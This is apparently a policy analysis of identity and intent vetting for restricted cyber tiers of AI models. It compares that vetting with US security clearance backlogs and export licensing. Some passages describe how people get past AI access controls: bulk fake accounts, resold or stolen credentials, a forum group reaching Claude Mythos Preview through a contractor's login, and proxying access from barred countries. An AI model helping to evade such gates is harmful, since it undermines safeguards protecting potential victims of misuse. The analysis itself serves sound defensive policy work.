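### Applying again

Rejected applicants can apply again. If an attacker has a 10% chance of approval on each try, independent of the others, the chance of at least one approval in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. So 41 of the 100 attackers would get in instead of ten. With Anthropic's seven-day wait between applications and its two-day target for Defense Access decisions, five tries would take about 38 days.

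Under the same assumption, giving everyone a second try would cut the number of honest applicants wrongly rejected from 495 to about 25, but it would also let in nine more attackers.

Real tries are not independent, however. Suppose that ten of the 100 attackers hold papers good enough to pass every time and the other 90 hold papers that never pass. The check admits 10% of attackers on the first try and the same ten people after five tries. Honest applicants get stuck in the same way, since a self-taught tester without a certificate fails the fifth time for the same reason as the first. Reviewers who keep the old files can do better still, because a story that changes between applications is a warning sign.

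An attacker who learns why an application failed can fix the problem and improve with each try. NIST therefore requires identity services to keep failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. OpenAI's support staff can't tell applicants which check they failed, which offers similar protection but also leaves honest applicants guessing.

An attacker may also return under a different identity. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who use bots to register fake accounts in bulk, pool the free credits and resell access to AI models. A configuration error at one such service, Poison Claude, revealed nearly 900 active users. They were buying ordinary access, which requires far less proof than a security tier, but the case shows that people will create fake identities even when the reward is only a discount.

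Programs can make it harder for one person to use several identities. An earlier OpenAI check, for organizations that connect to its models through software, accepted each government ID for only one organization every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. With a single ID, one person would need almost a year to verify five organizations. NIST also permits a service to compare a new applicant's face with those of everyone already enrolled, if no more than one search in 1,000 produces a false match. At that rate, the software could still mistake ten of 10,000 honest applicants for someone else, such as a twin, so NIST requires a person to review the match before the service refuses anyone.

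### When to approve

How sure a reviewer should be depends on what is at stake on each side. Let p be the chance that an applicant will misuse the capability, B the benefit of a legitimate user's access, and H the harm from a malicious user's. Approval gains (1 − p) × B on average and loses p × H. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

(1 − p) × B > p × H, which rearranges to p < B/(B + H)

If the harm from approving a dishonest applicant is a thousand times the benefit of approving an honest one, the limit on an acceptable chance of dishonesty is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An applicant who is 99.5% likely to be honest should then be rejected, although this is hard on the honest applicants, who are most of the people in that position.

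The program with 10,000 applicants narrowly fails this test, because the people it approves have an average 0.106% chance of being attackers. Its 9,405 legitimate members produce 9,405 units of benefit and its ten attackers do 10,000 units of harm, so approving no one would be slightly better. Admitting everyone would be far worse, with a net loss of about 90,000 units. At these error rates, the check is the best of the three options only if H is between about 5.5 and 940 times B. Below that range, the benefit lost by rejecting 495 honest people exceeds the harm prevented by rejecting 90 attackers. Above it, the harm done by the ten approved attackers exceeds the benefit from the legitimate members.

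Under this rule, a low share of attackers among rejected applicants does not prove that a program is too strict. A rejected applicant has a 15% chance of being malicious, about 150 times the limit, so rejection is correct on the available evidence, even though most rejected applicants are not malicious. Better evidence would help, and asking for one more document may be enough to bring an honest applicant under the limit.

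Nobody has measured B or H, and they differ between tiers. Anthropic's filters still block most exploit work for Defense Access members, so a malicious member of that tier can do less harm. The program can therefore reasonably accept a higher chance of misuse there in exchange for speed.

An ungated alternative seems at first to argue for looser approval, since rejected attackers can simply download a model. But rejected defenders can download it too. What counts is the difference the gate makes, and an open-weight model shrinks that difference for both sides. If it gives everyone 80% of what the gated model would, both B and H fall by 80% and the limit stays where it was. The limit moves only if the open model serves one side better than the other:

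| Situation | Benefit the gate adds | Harm the gate adds | Highest acceptable chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Open model gives both sides 80% | 0.2 | 200 | 0.1% |
| Open model gives attackers 95%, defenders 80% | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% |
| Open model gives attackers 50%, defenders 95% | 0.05 | 500 | 0.01% |

The evidence on which row applies is thin. AISI's December tests suggest that open models can do much everyday defensive work and that gated models mainly add the ability to break strong defences. If so, the strongest models may belong nearer the last row, and the rule for them should be tighter. But defenders of well-protected networks also gain from access, which is a reason for a looser rule.

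As open models catch up, the gate adds less but each review costs the same, so a program has more and more reason to make its checks cheaper or drop the gate. Approving riskier people while keeping the gate would make sense only in the case shown in the third row.

### Attackers who pass, or never apply

Better vetting would not prevent some failures. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day in April when Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic had itself chosen every organization in that release, but one forum member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had been using the model for about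 two weeks when the press found out. Its members reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

Accounts can also change hands after approval. To test whether a criminal could buy a bank account that had already passed identity checks, the company Resistant AI monitored sellers and then made a purchase. According to FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025), vendors often bundle the login with the linked email account and the documents used to open the account, so a buyer can answer many of the questions a bank would ask later. The same trade in approved AI accounts would defeat even a perfect entry check, because the check would have correctly approved a real person before the account was sold.

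Approved insiders are the hardest case for vetting. According to CyberScoop, Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint. In 2023 they and a third man, Angelo Martino, attacked several American victims with ALPHV BlackCat ransomware. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reports prison terms of four years each for Goldberg and Martin. One victim paid the three about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. Martin became Martino's coworker after the conspiracy had begun, according to a later Justice Department announcement.

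In 2023 Goldberg could have shown a reviewer a real name, employer and skills. Background checks, which Anthropic requires of Red Team organizations, find only what someone has already discovered. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens face the same problem with approved staff.

### Monitoring in place of stricter entry

A program that can't keep every attacker out can still limit the harm one does inside, which lowers H in the approval rule. Suppose an undetected attacker would keep access for a year and do harm at a steady pace, and that monitoring has a 5% chance each day of detecting the attacker. The attacker then lasts about 20 days on average, H falls from 1,000 times B to about 55 times B, and the highest acceptable chance of misuse rises from 0.1% to 1.8%. The chance in the unscreened pool is only 1%, so a program with monitoring this good could admit every applicant and still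 do more good than harm, though a light check would improve the result.

The calculation overstates the benefit of monitoring, since an attacker who needs a single exploit may have it by the end of the first afternoon. The low base rate of attackers is also a problem again. Suppose monitoring flags nine of the ten attackers among the 9,415 members, and also 1% of the honest ones. Of the 103 flagged accounts, 94 would belong to legitimate users. Automatically closing every flagged account would do to those users what OpenAI did by mistake to some Daybreak Blue users, so people need to review the flags, and they may be the same scarce people who decide applications.

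Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that "user-account verification is just not enough", because criminals break into a machine as it logs in and hijack its credential. Litan wants companies to profile users' normal behaviour and examine every interaction with the model. Anthropic's data retention rule makes some of this possible. Members exempt from the rule are harder to monitor, and they may include the organizations whose secrets attackers most want.

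Seat limits reduce the number of credentials a thief can steal. If each user had a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 31% for a team with all 75 Red Team seats and 12% for a team with the 25 seats of Specialized Access. Anthropic advises organizations approved for several tiers to give most staff the lowest tier, and it requires members of the upper two to turn off API keys.

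Revoking access only helps if it happens quickly. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, but the customer will often know first that a laptop is missing or an employee has left. An opinion article in TechRadar argued that restricted access is only the vendor's admission process, and that each customer should name one person who can shut off the model without convening a committee. It also recommended keeping logs where the model can't alter them. A verification program could ask for both before granting access, and a customer could meet these requirements more easily than it could prove its employees' intentions.

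### The case against heavy checks

Kurz mainly criticizes what he calls flat maximum verification, in which everyone must meet the highest standard of proof at the start. He grants that the approach is coherent and easy to administer, especially for high-risk capabilities. But he objects that it "exports suspicion from the hardest case to all cases", collects data that most users' activities don't call for, and turns away people who cannot meet a standard they did not need to meet. He proposes that people start with as little as a contact address and prove more only when they want to do something more consequential. They could then reuse the proof with other services. His design is untested, and a proof that many services accept would be more valuable to a thief.

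The companies' tiers already follow part of this advice by not requiring approval for ordinary secure coding. In biology, Marshall and colleagues label each test question by topic and pathogen, which would let a developer define more precisely what needs approval.

Privacy remains a concern for people who do have to apply. A collection of penetration testers' passports would interest intelligence services. Anthropic says it collects the minimum, doesn't train its models on identity data, and uses an outside company, Persona, whose contract restricts what it may do with the data. The contract does let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, not just to check the applicant. Outsourcing also adds another company that could be breached, although a specialist may protect documents better than an AI developer would.

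Identity software shuts out some people more than others. In the study by Fatima and colleagues, one product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain, while two of the five treated all groups alike. Blind applicants struggle to take the required photographs. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of government services, describes a blind participant who used an AI tool to confirm that he had photographed his ID correctly. NIST limits the face-matching software's error rate for any group to 25% above the overall rate, and recommends trained "trusted referees" who can handle people the automated process fails. References who know the applicant can also vouch for them. These alternatives take staff time that automation was meant to save.

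Anthropic bars individuals from its two upper tiers whatever their record, so independent researchers are rejected by rule rather than by mistake. The argument for the rule is that an organization can supervise its staff, control their devices and answer for what they do, while an individual offers none of this. That argument has force where harm could be severe. But Goldberg and Martin both had employers, and an independent researcher with ten years of credited discoveries may well present a lower risk than the least-known of a large firm's 75 testers. Case-by-case review would identify that difference, if the program had the resources for it.

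Excluding whole countries is cruder still. OpenAI's earlier organization check accepted IDs only from supported countries, so an honest hospital analyst elsewhere could not qualify. Some developers get round such limits. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, citing the think tank ChinaTalk, describes vendors who route requests from mainland China through intermediary servers and sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the usual price. Country limits therefore do the most harm to people who obey them. Companies answer that governments impose some of these limits, and that a reviewer can't verify a business in a country whose registries are closed or whose government could force the applicant to hand over its access. Seats tied to named staff would be harder to resell than the ordinary accounts in that market, so a country rule may be harder to evade for the verified tiers than for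 the public models.

Paperwork favours large firms because they can spread it over more people. If a Red Team application takes 30 hours, that is 24 minutes per tester at a firm with 75 testers and 15 hours per tester at a firm with two. Anthropic's separate route for small firms lowers the standard of evidence but not necessarily the hours. Its requirement that a business registration be at least a year old slows down anyone setting up a shell company, but a patient criminal group or a foreign state can register one now and wait. A new two-person firm can't wait a year if it has a client this month.

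## Security clearances: what a large backlog did and how it was reduced

Anthropic and OpenAI began vetting users in 2026 and publish almost no figures about it. The US government has vetted people for decades, and its records show how long each stage takes and what happens when a large backlog builds up. A security clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with classified information, and the two main levels are Secret and Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations.

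### The stages of a clearance

A government agency or contractor has to sponsor anyone applying for a clearance, usually after making a job offer. During initiation, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and the sponsor checks it and sends it to the investigators. During investigation, DCSA collects criminal, credit and other records and may interview the applicant and people who know them. During adjudication, a specialist reads the finished file and decides whether the person is eligible.

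According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, some intelligence agencies also use polygraph tests and medical or psychological exams, and the whole process takes nine to twelve months on average.

The *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026) to a House committee reports that DCSA conducted 426,400 Secret-level and 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, or about 1,560 a day. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will need advanced cyber tools, a number of the same order as DCSA's total for that year.

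### The backlog from 2018 to 2026

| Date | Investigations pending |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | 725,000 |
| September 2024 | Just over 290,000 (259,000 counting first-time cases only) |
| September 2025 | 162,000 |
| December 2025 | 109,000 |
| March 2026 | 100,696 |
| June 2026 | 121,000 |

Overbaugh, who became DCSA's acting director in November 2025, gave the 725,000 and 290,000 figures. The others come from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials that oversees vetting reform. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives the exact March count. The council's counts since 2022 include only first-time investigations, while earlier counts also included rechecks of people who already had clearances. Part of the fall since 2018 therefore comes from a change in what officials count.

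The usual explanation for the 2018 peak is a loss of capacity. In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran the investigations, dropped its largest fieldwork contractor, USIS, after hackers broke into the company's network. Recovery was quick once it began. ExecutiveGov reported that the average Top Secret case took 305 days in 2019 and 135 a year later, and that pending adjudications fell from 160,000 to 74,100.

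Waits then grew again. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a statement for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, showed that average times for Top Secret clearances rose from 127 days in late 2022 to 206 in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Czyz pointed to a delayed computer system that the Pentagon had planned to finish in 2019. By 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running. Overbaugh blamed earlier leaders, who in his view had cared more about marketing than about the agency's core work.

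Neither explanation fits the recovery very well, because the backlog fell by well over half while the new system was still unfinished, and the fall began under the leaders Overbaugh criticized. In late 2024 the director set up a small team of specialists to find steps the agency could streamline, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog*. DCSA approved the team's first "quick wins" that December. Smith (2025) reported that the backlog had fallen 24% by April 2025, from 291,200 to 222,700. The agency also paid for overtime, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does it Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025).

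Lower demand probably helped reduce the backlog later on. The steepest quarterly drop, from 162,000 to 109,000, came at the end of 2025, during a government shutdown that lasted from October 1 to November 12. DCSA (2025) announced on the first day that its office for contractors couldn't release new requests to investigators until Congress passed a budget. Agencies had also cut staff that year. The process changes account for most of the first year's decline, which came before the shutdown, but the published counts don't show how much of the last 53,000 came from faster work and how much from fewer applicants.

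Requests began rising again in February 2026, partly because of military and seasonal hiring, and the backlog grew by about a fifth that spring.

### What the waiting cost

Clearance delays most clearly hurt employers, who have chosen someone and can't put them to work. In September 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while it tried to rebuild after the previous year's cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The Performance Accountability Council wrote that many qualified people had given up on government work rather than go through vetting.

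Contractors may have to pay people who can't yet do the job, and they often pass on the cost. The best figures are for a delay that comes after the clearance, when an office must formally admit a cleared person to a particular category of intelligence. At a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, a Pentagon official described an Air Force pilot project that shortened this step by 60% to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost work. He said the money had been going to "people reading a newspaper". His very rough estimate was that the loss across the Pentagon might reach billions of dollars.

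He called the delay administrative, not a security process. Anthropic's cloud customers face a small version of this delay between approval and first use.

### How the queue moved to adjudication

When investigators sped up, adjudicators received finished cases faster than they could decide them. At the end of 2024, about 35,000 cases for contractors' employees were in investigation and 2,000 were in adjudication. By February 21, 2026, the figures were 13,500 and 12,200. Donna McLeod, a DCSA adviser, told the March meeting that drawing down the investigations had caused a massive influx of cases into adjudication.

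A slow stage limits how many cases reach the next one, so speeding it up can create a backlog there. Suppose adjudicators can decide 100 cases a day and investigators finish 95. Almost no files wait for a decision. If the investigators then raise their output to 130, the adjudicators' backlog grows by 30 a day, or 900 in a month, even though the adjudicators are working as fast as before.

Contractors' employees gained little from the shrinking backlog. The fastest 90% of their Top Secret cases took an average of 239 days in late 2024. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives an average of 227 days a year later. Over the same period, DCSA's overall backlog of investigations fell by more than half. The average lagged partly because it covers only completed cases, so closing the oldest ones raises it for a while. The Performance Accountability Council gave this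 as one reason reported times stayed high.

McLeod expected faster adjudication within a quarter because her colleagues were closing the simple new cases first. But in September, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that contractors' Top Secret cases were taking 243 days on average: 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. Secret cases took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. DCSA had improved one stage, but contractors still had to wait for the final decision.

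Automation has helped more with decisions than with any other stage. The eVetting service applies fixed rules to finished files and approves those with no issues or only minor ones. In 2025 it made more than 102,000 favourable decisions for 34 agencies and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, about 41 per case. Files that don't qualify go to a person, so the software doesn't reject anyone. DCSA is also using AI during investigations. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an agency official said the aim was for AI to make "little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". Three months after that article appeared, contractors' Top Secret investigations still took 97 days on average, so "months to hours" can describe only parts of the work or some cases.

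### Why "fastest 90%" and "all cases" differ

These are five official averages for Top Secret cases in 2026:

| Average days | Period | Whose cases | Stages covered | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | End of March | DCSA's customers | Investigation | Fastest 90% |
| 90 | January to March | DCSA's customers | Investigation | Fastest 90% |
| 108 | January to March | DCSA's customers | Investigation | All |
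| 148 | January to March | Government-wide | Whole process | Fastest 90% |
| 243 | Reported in September | Defense contractors | Whole process | All |

Congress introduced the "fastest 90%" measure in 2004. It leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so it can hide long delays. If nine cases take 100 days each and the tenth takes 600, the fastest 90% average 100 days and all ten average 150. The council switched to counting all cases in mid-2026 and warned that reported times would look longer. Comparing 57 days with 243 does not show that clearances have become four times slower, because the two figures cover different stages and different applicants and were counted in different ways.

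The council published the 57-day figure as the speed reached by the end of the quarter. Its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter on the same measure, probably because the 90-day figure covers all three months.

Some of the older numbers were wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 36 of 42 timeliness statistics, or 86%, were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from DCSA's method. The correct method drops the slowest tenth of cases by total time and then averages each stage over the remaining cases. DCSA also dropped the slowest tenth separately at each stage. A case that passed quickly through initiation and then spent a year in investigation therefore counted towards the first average but not the second, which made the stages look shorter than they were. The corrected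 average for initiation at one agency was 36 days instead of 28. The error also made it appear that the Pentagon had met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 until the autumn of 2024, so its figure of 169 days for Top Secret investigations in mid-2024 was probably too low. The later improvement may therefore be larger than reported.

GAO also found that the measured processing time began only when the applicant submitted the form. Filling it in typically took three to ten days, and correcting a faulty one took another two to five. DCSA found errors in 5% of applications, while the US Agency for International Development found them in half. Incomplete packages take longer to correct once they reach investigators, who sent back 2.9% of cases in the spring of 2026. Each of these took an average of 12.5 days to correct.

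### Starting work before the decision

Most new workers start before their full investigation is finished, because an agency can make a preliminary determination after checking the form, the fingerprints and the records most likely to reveal a problem. About 80% of the workers going through vetting can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, although only about half the agencies supplied data. In early 2026 these determinations took an average of 23 days for high-risk posts, which include Top Secret ones, and eight days for moderate-risk posts. Thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 favourable determinations in 2025 and saved an estimated 132 days on each.

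Interim clearances for contractors fall under a separate rule. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for recruiters, notes that no figure is published for how long they take. DCSA plans to grant more interim Secret clearances through automated rules.

The government knowingly accepts the risk that someone may do sensitive work for a few months after only partial checks, and that an agency may later have to remove them. Officials evidently think this is better than leaving the post empty.

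Reciprocity, where one agency accepts another's clearance, should spare people a second investigation. It works well inside the Pentagon, where DCSA authorizes transfers within about two days. It is harder to judge between agencies, because GAO's *Federal Workforce* found that the officials in charge lacked good data on how often it works. MeriTalk reported that 22 of 31 agencies in a 2024 survey named poor or incomplete computer records as their main obstacle. The intelligence agencies tell applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process.

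### Alerts in place of rechecks

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances about every five years. It now enrols them in continuous vetting, which automatically searches criminal, financial and other records and sends an alert when it finds a possible problem. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations in June 2026. It estimates that continuous vetting finds problem behaviour three years earlier for people in high-risk posts and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones. Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per 100 people enrolled each quarter.

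Even at that low rate, the roughly 984,000 contractor personnel enrolled would generate some 11,000 such alerts a quarter. Across the government, the number of alerts that someone had to review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by mid-2025. Monitoring relieved investigators of one kind of work, but they also have to follow up the serious alerts, and the backlog of these follow-ups tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 cases in the spring of 2026. The council named this backlog as one cause of the growing inventory.

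Many people keep working while an alert about them is open, but a move to a new contract may stall until someone resolves it. At the Department of Homeland Security, the average time to resolve an alert ranged from about 15 to 71 days among component agencies. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that DCSA was gathering more data on alerts after contractors complained. The contractors had also asked the agency to go through the company's security officer, who knows whether the person still works there and how to reach them.

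### Who fails, and who passes and betrays

Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon's office for clearance hearings and appeals, told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows* (Winkie, 2023) called the belief that mental health treatment endangers a clearance a "pervasive myth".

The 98% figure doesn't show how well the checks work. Sponsors rarely put forward someone they expect to fail, and people with something to hide may never apply. The same figure could come from very good checks and few bad applicants, or from poor checks that let most bad applicants through.

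Contractors' employees also have a protection against wrong rejection that neither AI company offers. Before the government can deny or revoke a clearance, it must write a statement of reasons, which Russell-Hunter's independent office reviews. In one year the office reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, nearly 9%, because they were factually or legally inaccurate. These errors occurred even though the people had been investigated at length. OpenAI's applicants can't learn which check they failed, so they can't point out a mistake.

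Wrong approvals come to light only when someone catches the person. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two polygraph tests during that time. He had received his clearance long before he began spying, so no entry check could have stopped him. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. His superiors had warned him about his handling of intelligence but left his access in place, and a larger investigations staff would not have changed that. Such known cases are rare among the millions of cleared people, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, so these cases cannot establish a rate.

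### What carries over to AI access

DCSA's record shows that an organization can decide more than half a million cases a year, which is the scale Anthropic may need. It also suggests a method, in which software approves the clearly good cases after the evidence is collected and people review the rest.

Vetting for AI access also has stages. If OpenAI or Anthropic automated identity checks without adding people to judge intent and credentials, the backlog would probably move to those reviewers, as it moved to DCSA's adjudicators. A company could notice this early by publishing how long each stage takes, from when an applicant opens the form to when the model first answers a request, and by counting every case.

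Interim security clearances are hard to copy for AI access. A preliminary determination lets a new government employee start the job they applied for. Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier of access during the review, which excludes the exploit work that most Red Team applicants want. A closer equivalent would be a few weeks of closely logged Red Team Access after an identity and employer check, limited to the applicant's own systems. This could be riskier than an interim clearance, because a new government employee usually works among colleagues and supervisors, while an attacker with interim access to a model could be alone and might need only one afternoon to do harm.

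AI companies can't match the depth of a clearance investigation, because they can't search government criminal files or send investigators to talk to an applicant's neighbours. An investigation that took the average of 243 days would also be too slow. Eight months is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, so reviewers would often approve people for capabilities that anyone could by then download. Detailed files are also dangerous to keep. In 2015 hackers compromised Office of Personnel Management records on more than 22 million people, including vetting files.

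The other big difference is that the government has no competitor. An engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance can't get one elsewhere, which is partly why the backlog could grow to 725,000 cases. Some people left for other jobs, but the employers they left still had to find replacements who would go through the same process. A security analyst who tires of waiting for Anthropic can run an open-weight model the same week, so an AI company would be unlikely to see a backlog as large as the one in 2018.

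## Export licenses and government approval of AI access

Foreign customers of American exporters, unlike people who need a security clearance, can often go elsewhere. While a company waits for a license to ship chipmaking equipment abroad, the buyer can order from a Japanese or Chinese supplier. The agency that grants these licenses also ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users of its strongest models.

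### Steps in a license decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, along with many firearms and some less sensitive military items. Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations it considers security risks, and most sales to them require a license. Each license covers particular items for particular buyers, so an exporter with a new customer may have to apply again.

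*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sets out the timetable for license applications. BIS has nine days for an initial review. It can then refer the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of their officials and, if necessary, to a more senior one. Within 90 calendar days, BIS must either resolve the application or refer it to the president. The clock stops only in a few circumstances, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

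The Bureau of Industry and Security decided 37,943 export license applications in fiscal 2023, taking 38 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. It approved 85%, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. Only 614 cases, about one in 60, reached the first committee, and 45 of those went on to the second.

An exporter who isn't sure whether an item needs a license can ask BIS to classify it. BIS closed 3,700 classification requests that year after an average of 201 days each, compared with 38 days to decide a license. An exporter who waited for a classification and then for a license would have spent about eight months.

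BIS also has a program that resembles Anthropic's approval of whole organizations. BIS vets a foreign company once, and exporters can then ship that company certain items without a separate license each time. At the end of fiscal 2023, it had approved only 11 companies in China and one in India. Because one approval can replace many license applications, withdrawing it can affect many shipments. BIS removed three plants in China from the program at the end of 2025 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

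### Official averages and exporters' surveys

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 60 days to decide an export license application in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. It decided about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. The agency calls this pace expeditious because 62 days is well within the 90-day limit and a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. Timura and Toussaint (2026) reported in January, in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years.

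Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS surveyed companies through three industry associations between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry and 94% from firms with more than 500 employees. Of the respondents, 56% said their applications took over 180 days on average, a third said 300 days or more, and only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit.

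The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran its own survey in July. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that this survey also drew 31 respondents, mainly from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare, and that only 20 or 21 answered some of the questions. Two-thirds of the companies had been waiting at least three months for licenses, and 31% had been waiting one to two years for some of them.

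| Whose applications | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| All decided applications, average | Fiscal 2023 | 38 |
| All decided applications, average | 2024 | 60 |
| All decided applications, average | 2025 | 62 |
| Chip exports to allies, average reported by the industry | First half of 2025 | 76 |
| Seven firms in the CSIS survey without China as a main market, median | Early 2026 | 135 |
| Twenty firms in the CSIS survey with China as a main market, median | Early 2026 | 210 |

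The surveys probably overstate the typical wait. Companies with a grievance have more reason to answer, and the associations that distributed the CSIS survey want faster licensing. CSIS acknowledges both problems. The council's question also counts a company that had one application stuck, even if 50 others went through quickly.

The official average covers a different mix of cases. Nearly half of the applications that BIS decided in fiscal 2023 were for military items or firearms, such as aircraft parts for Japan or rifles for Canada, and it approved 92% of those for military items. The average is therefore of little use to a chip-equipment maker that has waited seven months for a license to sell to China.

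### How held cases flatter the average

BIS calculates its average over the applications it has processed, so undecided applications don't count. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications in January. It decides 900 of them in 40 days each and holds the other 100 until senior officials settle a policy. In November it can truthfully report an average of 40 days, even though 100 applications have been pending for 300. Including that waiting time would raise the average to 66 days. If the office decides the held cases on day 400, the average for all 1,000 rises to 76 days. The published average is therefore lowest while the office is holding cases and rises when it clears them, as happened with security clearances.

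Hard cases were slower even before the recent delays. In fiscal 2022, applications involving China took an average of 77 days, compared with 40 for all applications, and the government denied or returned 30% of the China applications, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Because the average covers only decided applications, leaving such cases undecided excludes the slowest ones.

A returned application counts as processed. If the exporter must resubmit it, a new 90-day clock starts, and the case would show up in the official figures as two short reviews instead of one long one. In fiscal 2023, BIS returned almost 5,000 applications, more than eight times as many as it denied.

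Little's law can be used to check the official average wait of 62 days. BIS decided about 84 applications a day in 2025, counting weekends. If applications arrived at the same rate and waited 62 days on average, about 5,200 would have been pending at any time. A much higher count would show that the average wait was longer, but the annual report doesn't include the number of pending applications.

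Other reports suggest that the backlog grew. In *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics, two people familiar with the data said that the number of processed licenses fell by about 25% in 2025. A person familiar with the bureau's operations, who was defending it, said that applications fell by 15%. If both figures are right, and BIS kept up with applications in 2024, its backlog grew in 2025 by roughly 4,000 cases, or about seven weeks of work at its 2025 pace.

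### Staff losses and deliberate holds

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS processed 53% more license applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the unit that handles them went from 217 funded positions to 218. The number of applications per position rose from about 114 a year to 174. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016.

By the spring of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19%. At least 15 licensing officers had left, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Congress gave BIS 23% more money for 2026, but most of the increase pays for investigators and agents who enforce the rules, not for people who decide license applications.

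Bloomberg also found evidence of deliberate holds. Shortly after the Trump administration took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in effect in March 2025. According to people familiar with the matter, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license. Earlier under secretaries rarely commented on individual applications. Kessler reportedly told companies that complained about delays to call him. Several exporters in the CSIS survey said applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage while staff waited for guidance from the bureau's leaders.

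One senior official's review can become a bottleneck even if it is brief. BIS decided about 122 applications per working day in 2025. If Kessler spent two minutes on each, he would need about four hours a day. More licensing officers would not shorten his review, just as more investigators did not shorten the wait for clearance adjudicators. But Kessler has software that speeds up these checks and lets him block any license, so he may not open most of the applications.

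The administration disputes much of this. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change. The person defending the bureau said reports of the commerce secretary's involvement were false and that closer control had not caused a backlog. Officials also defend the closer control itself. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, praised Kessler for replacing proposed national limits on chip exports with strict case-by-case requirements. On this view, reviews are slower because officials are actually examining the applications.

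The timing complicates both explanations. The average had already risen from 38 days to 60 by 2024, before the staff losses and the pause, and rose only two more days in 2025. Something else had slowed decisions, perhaps new controls on Russia and China that made the cases harder. The small increase in 2025 doesn't rule out delays under the new administration, because leaving difficult cases undecided would keep the average down.

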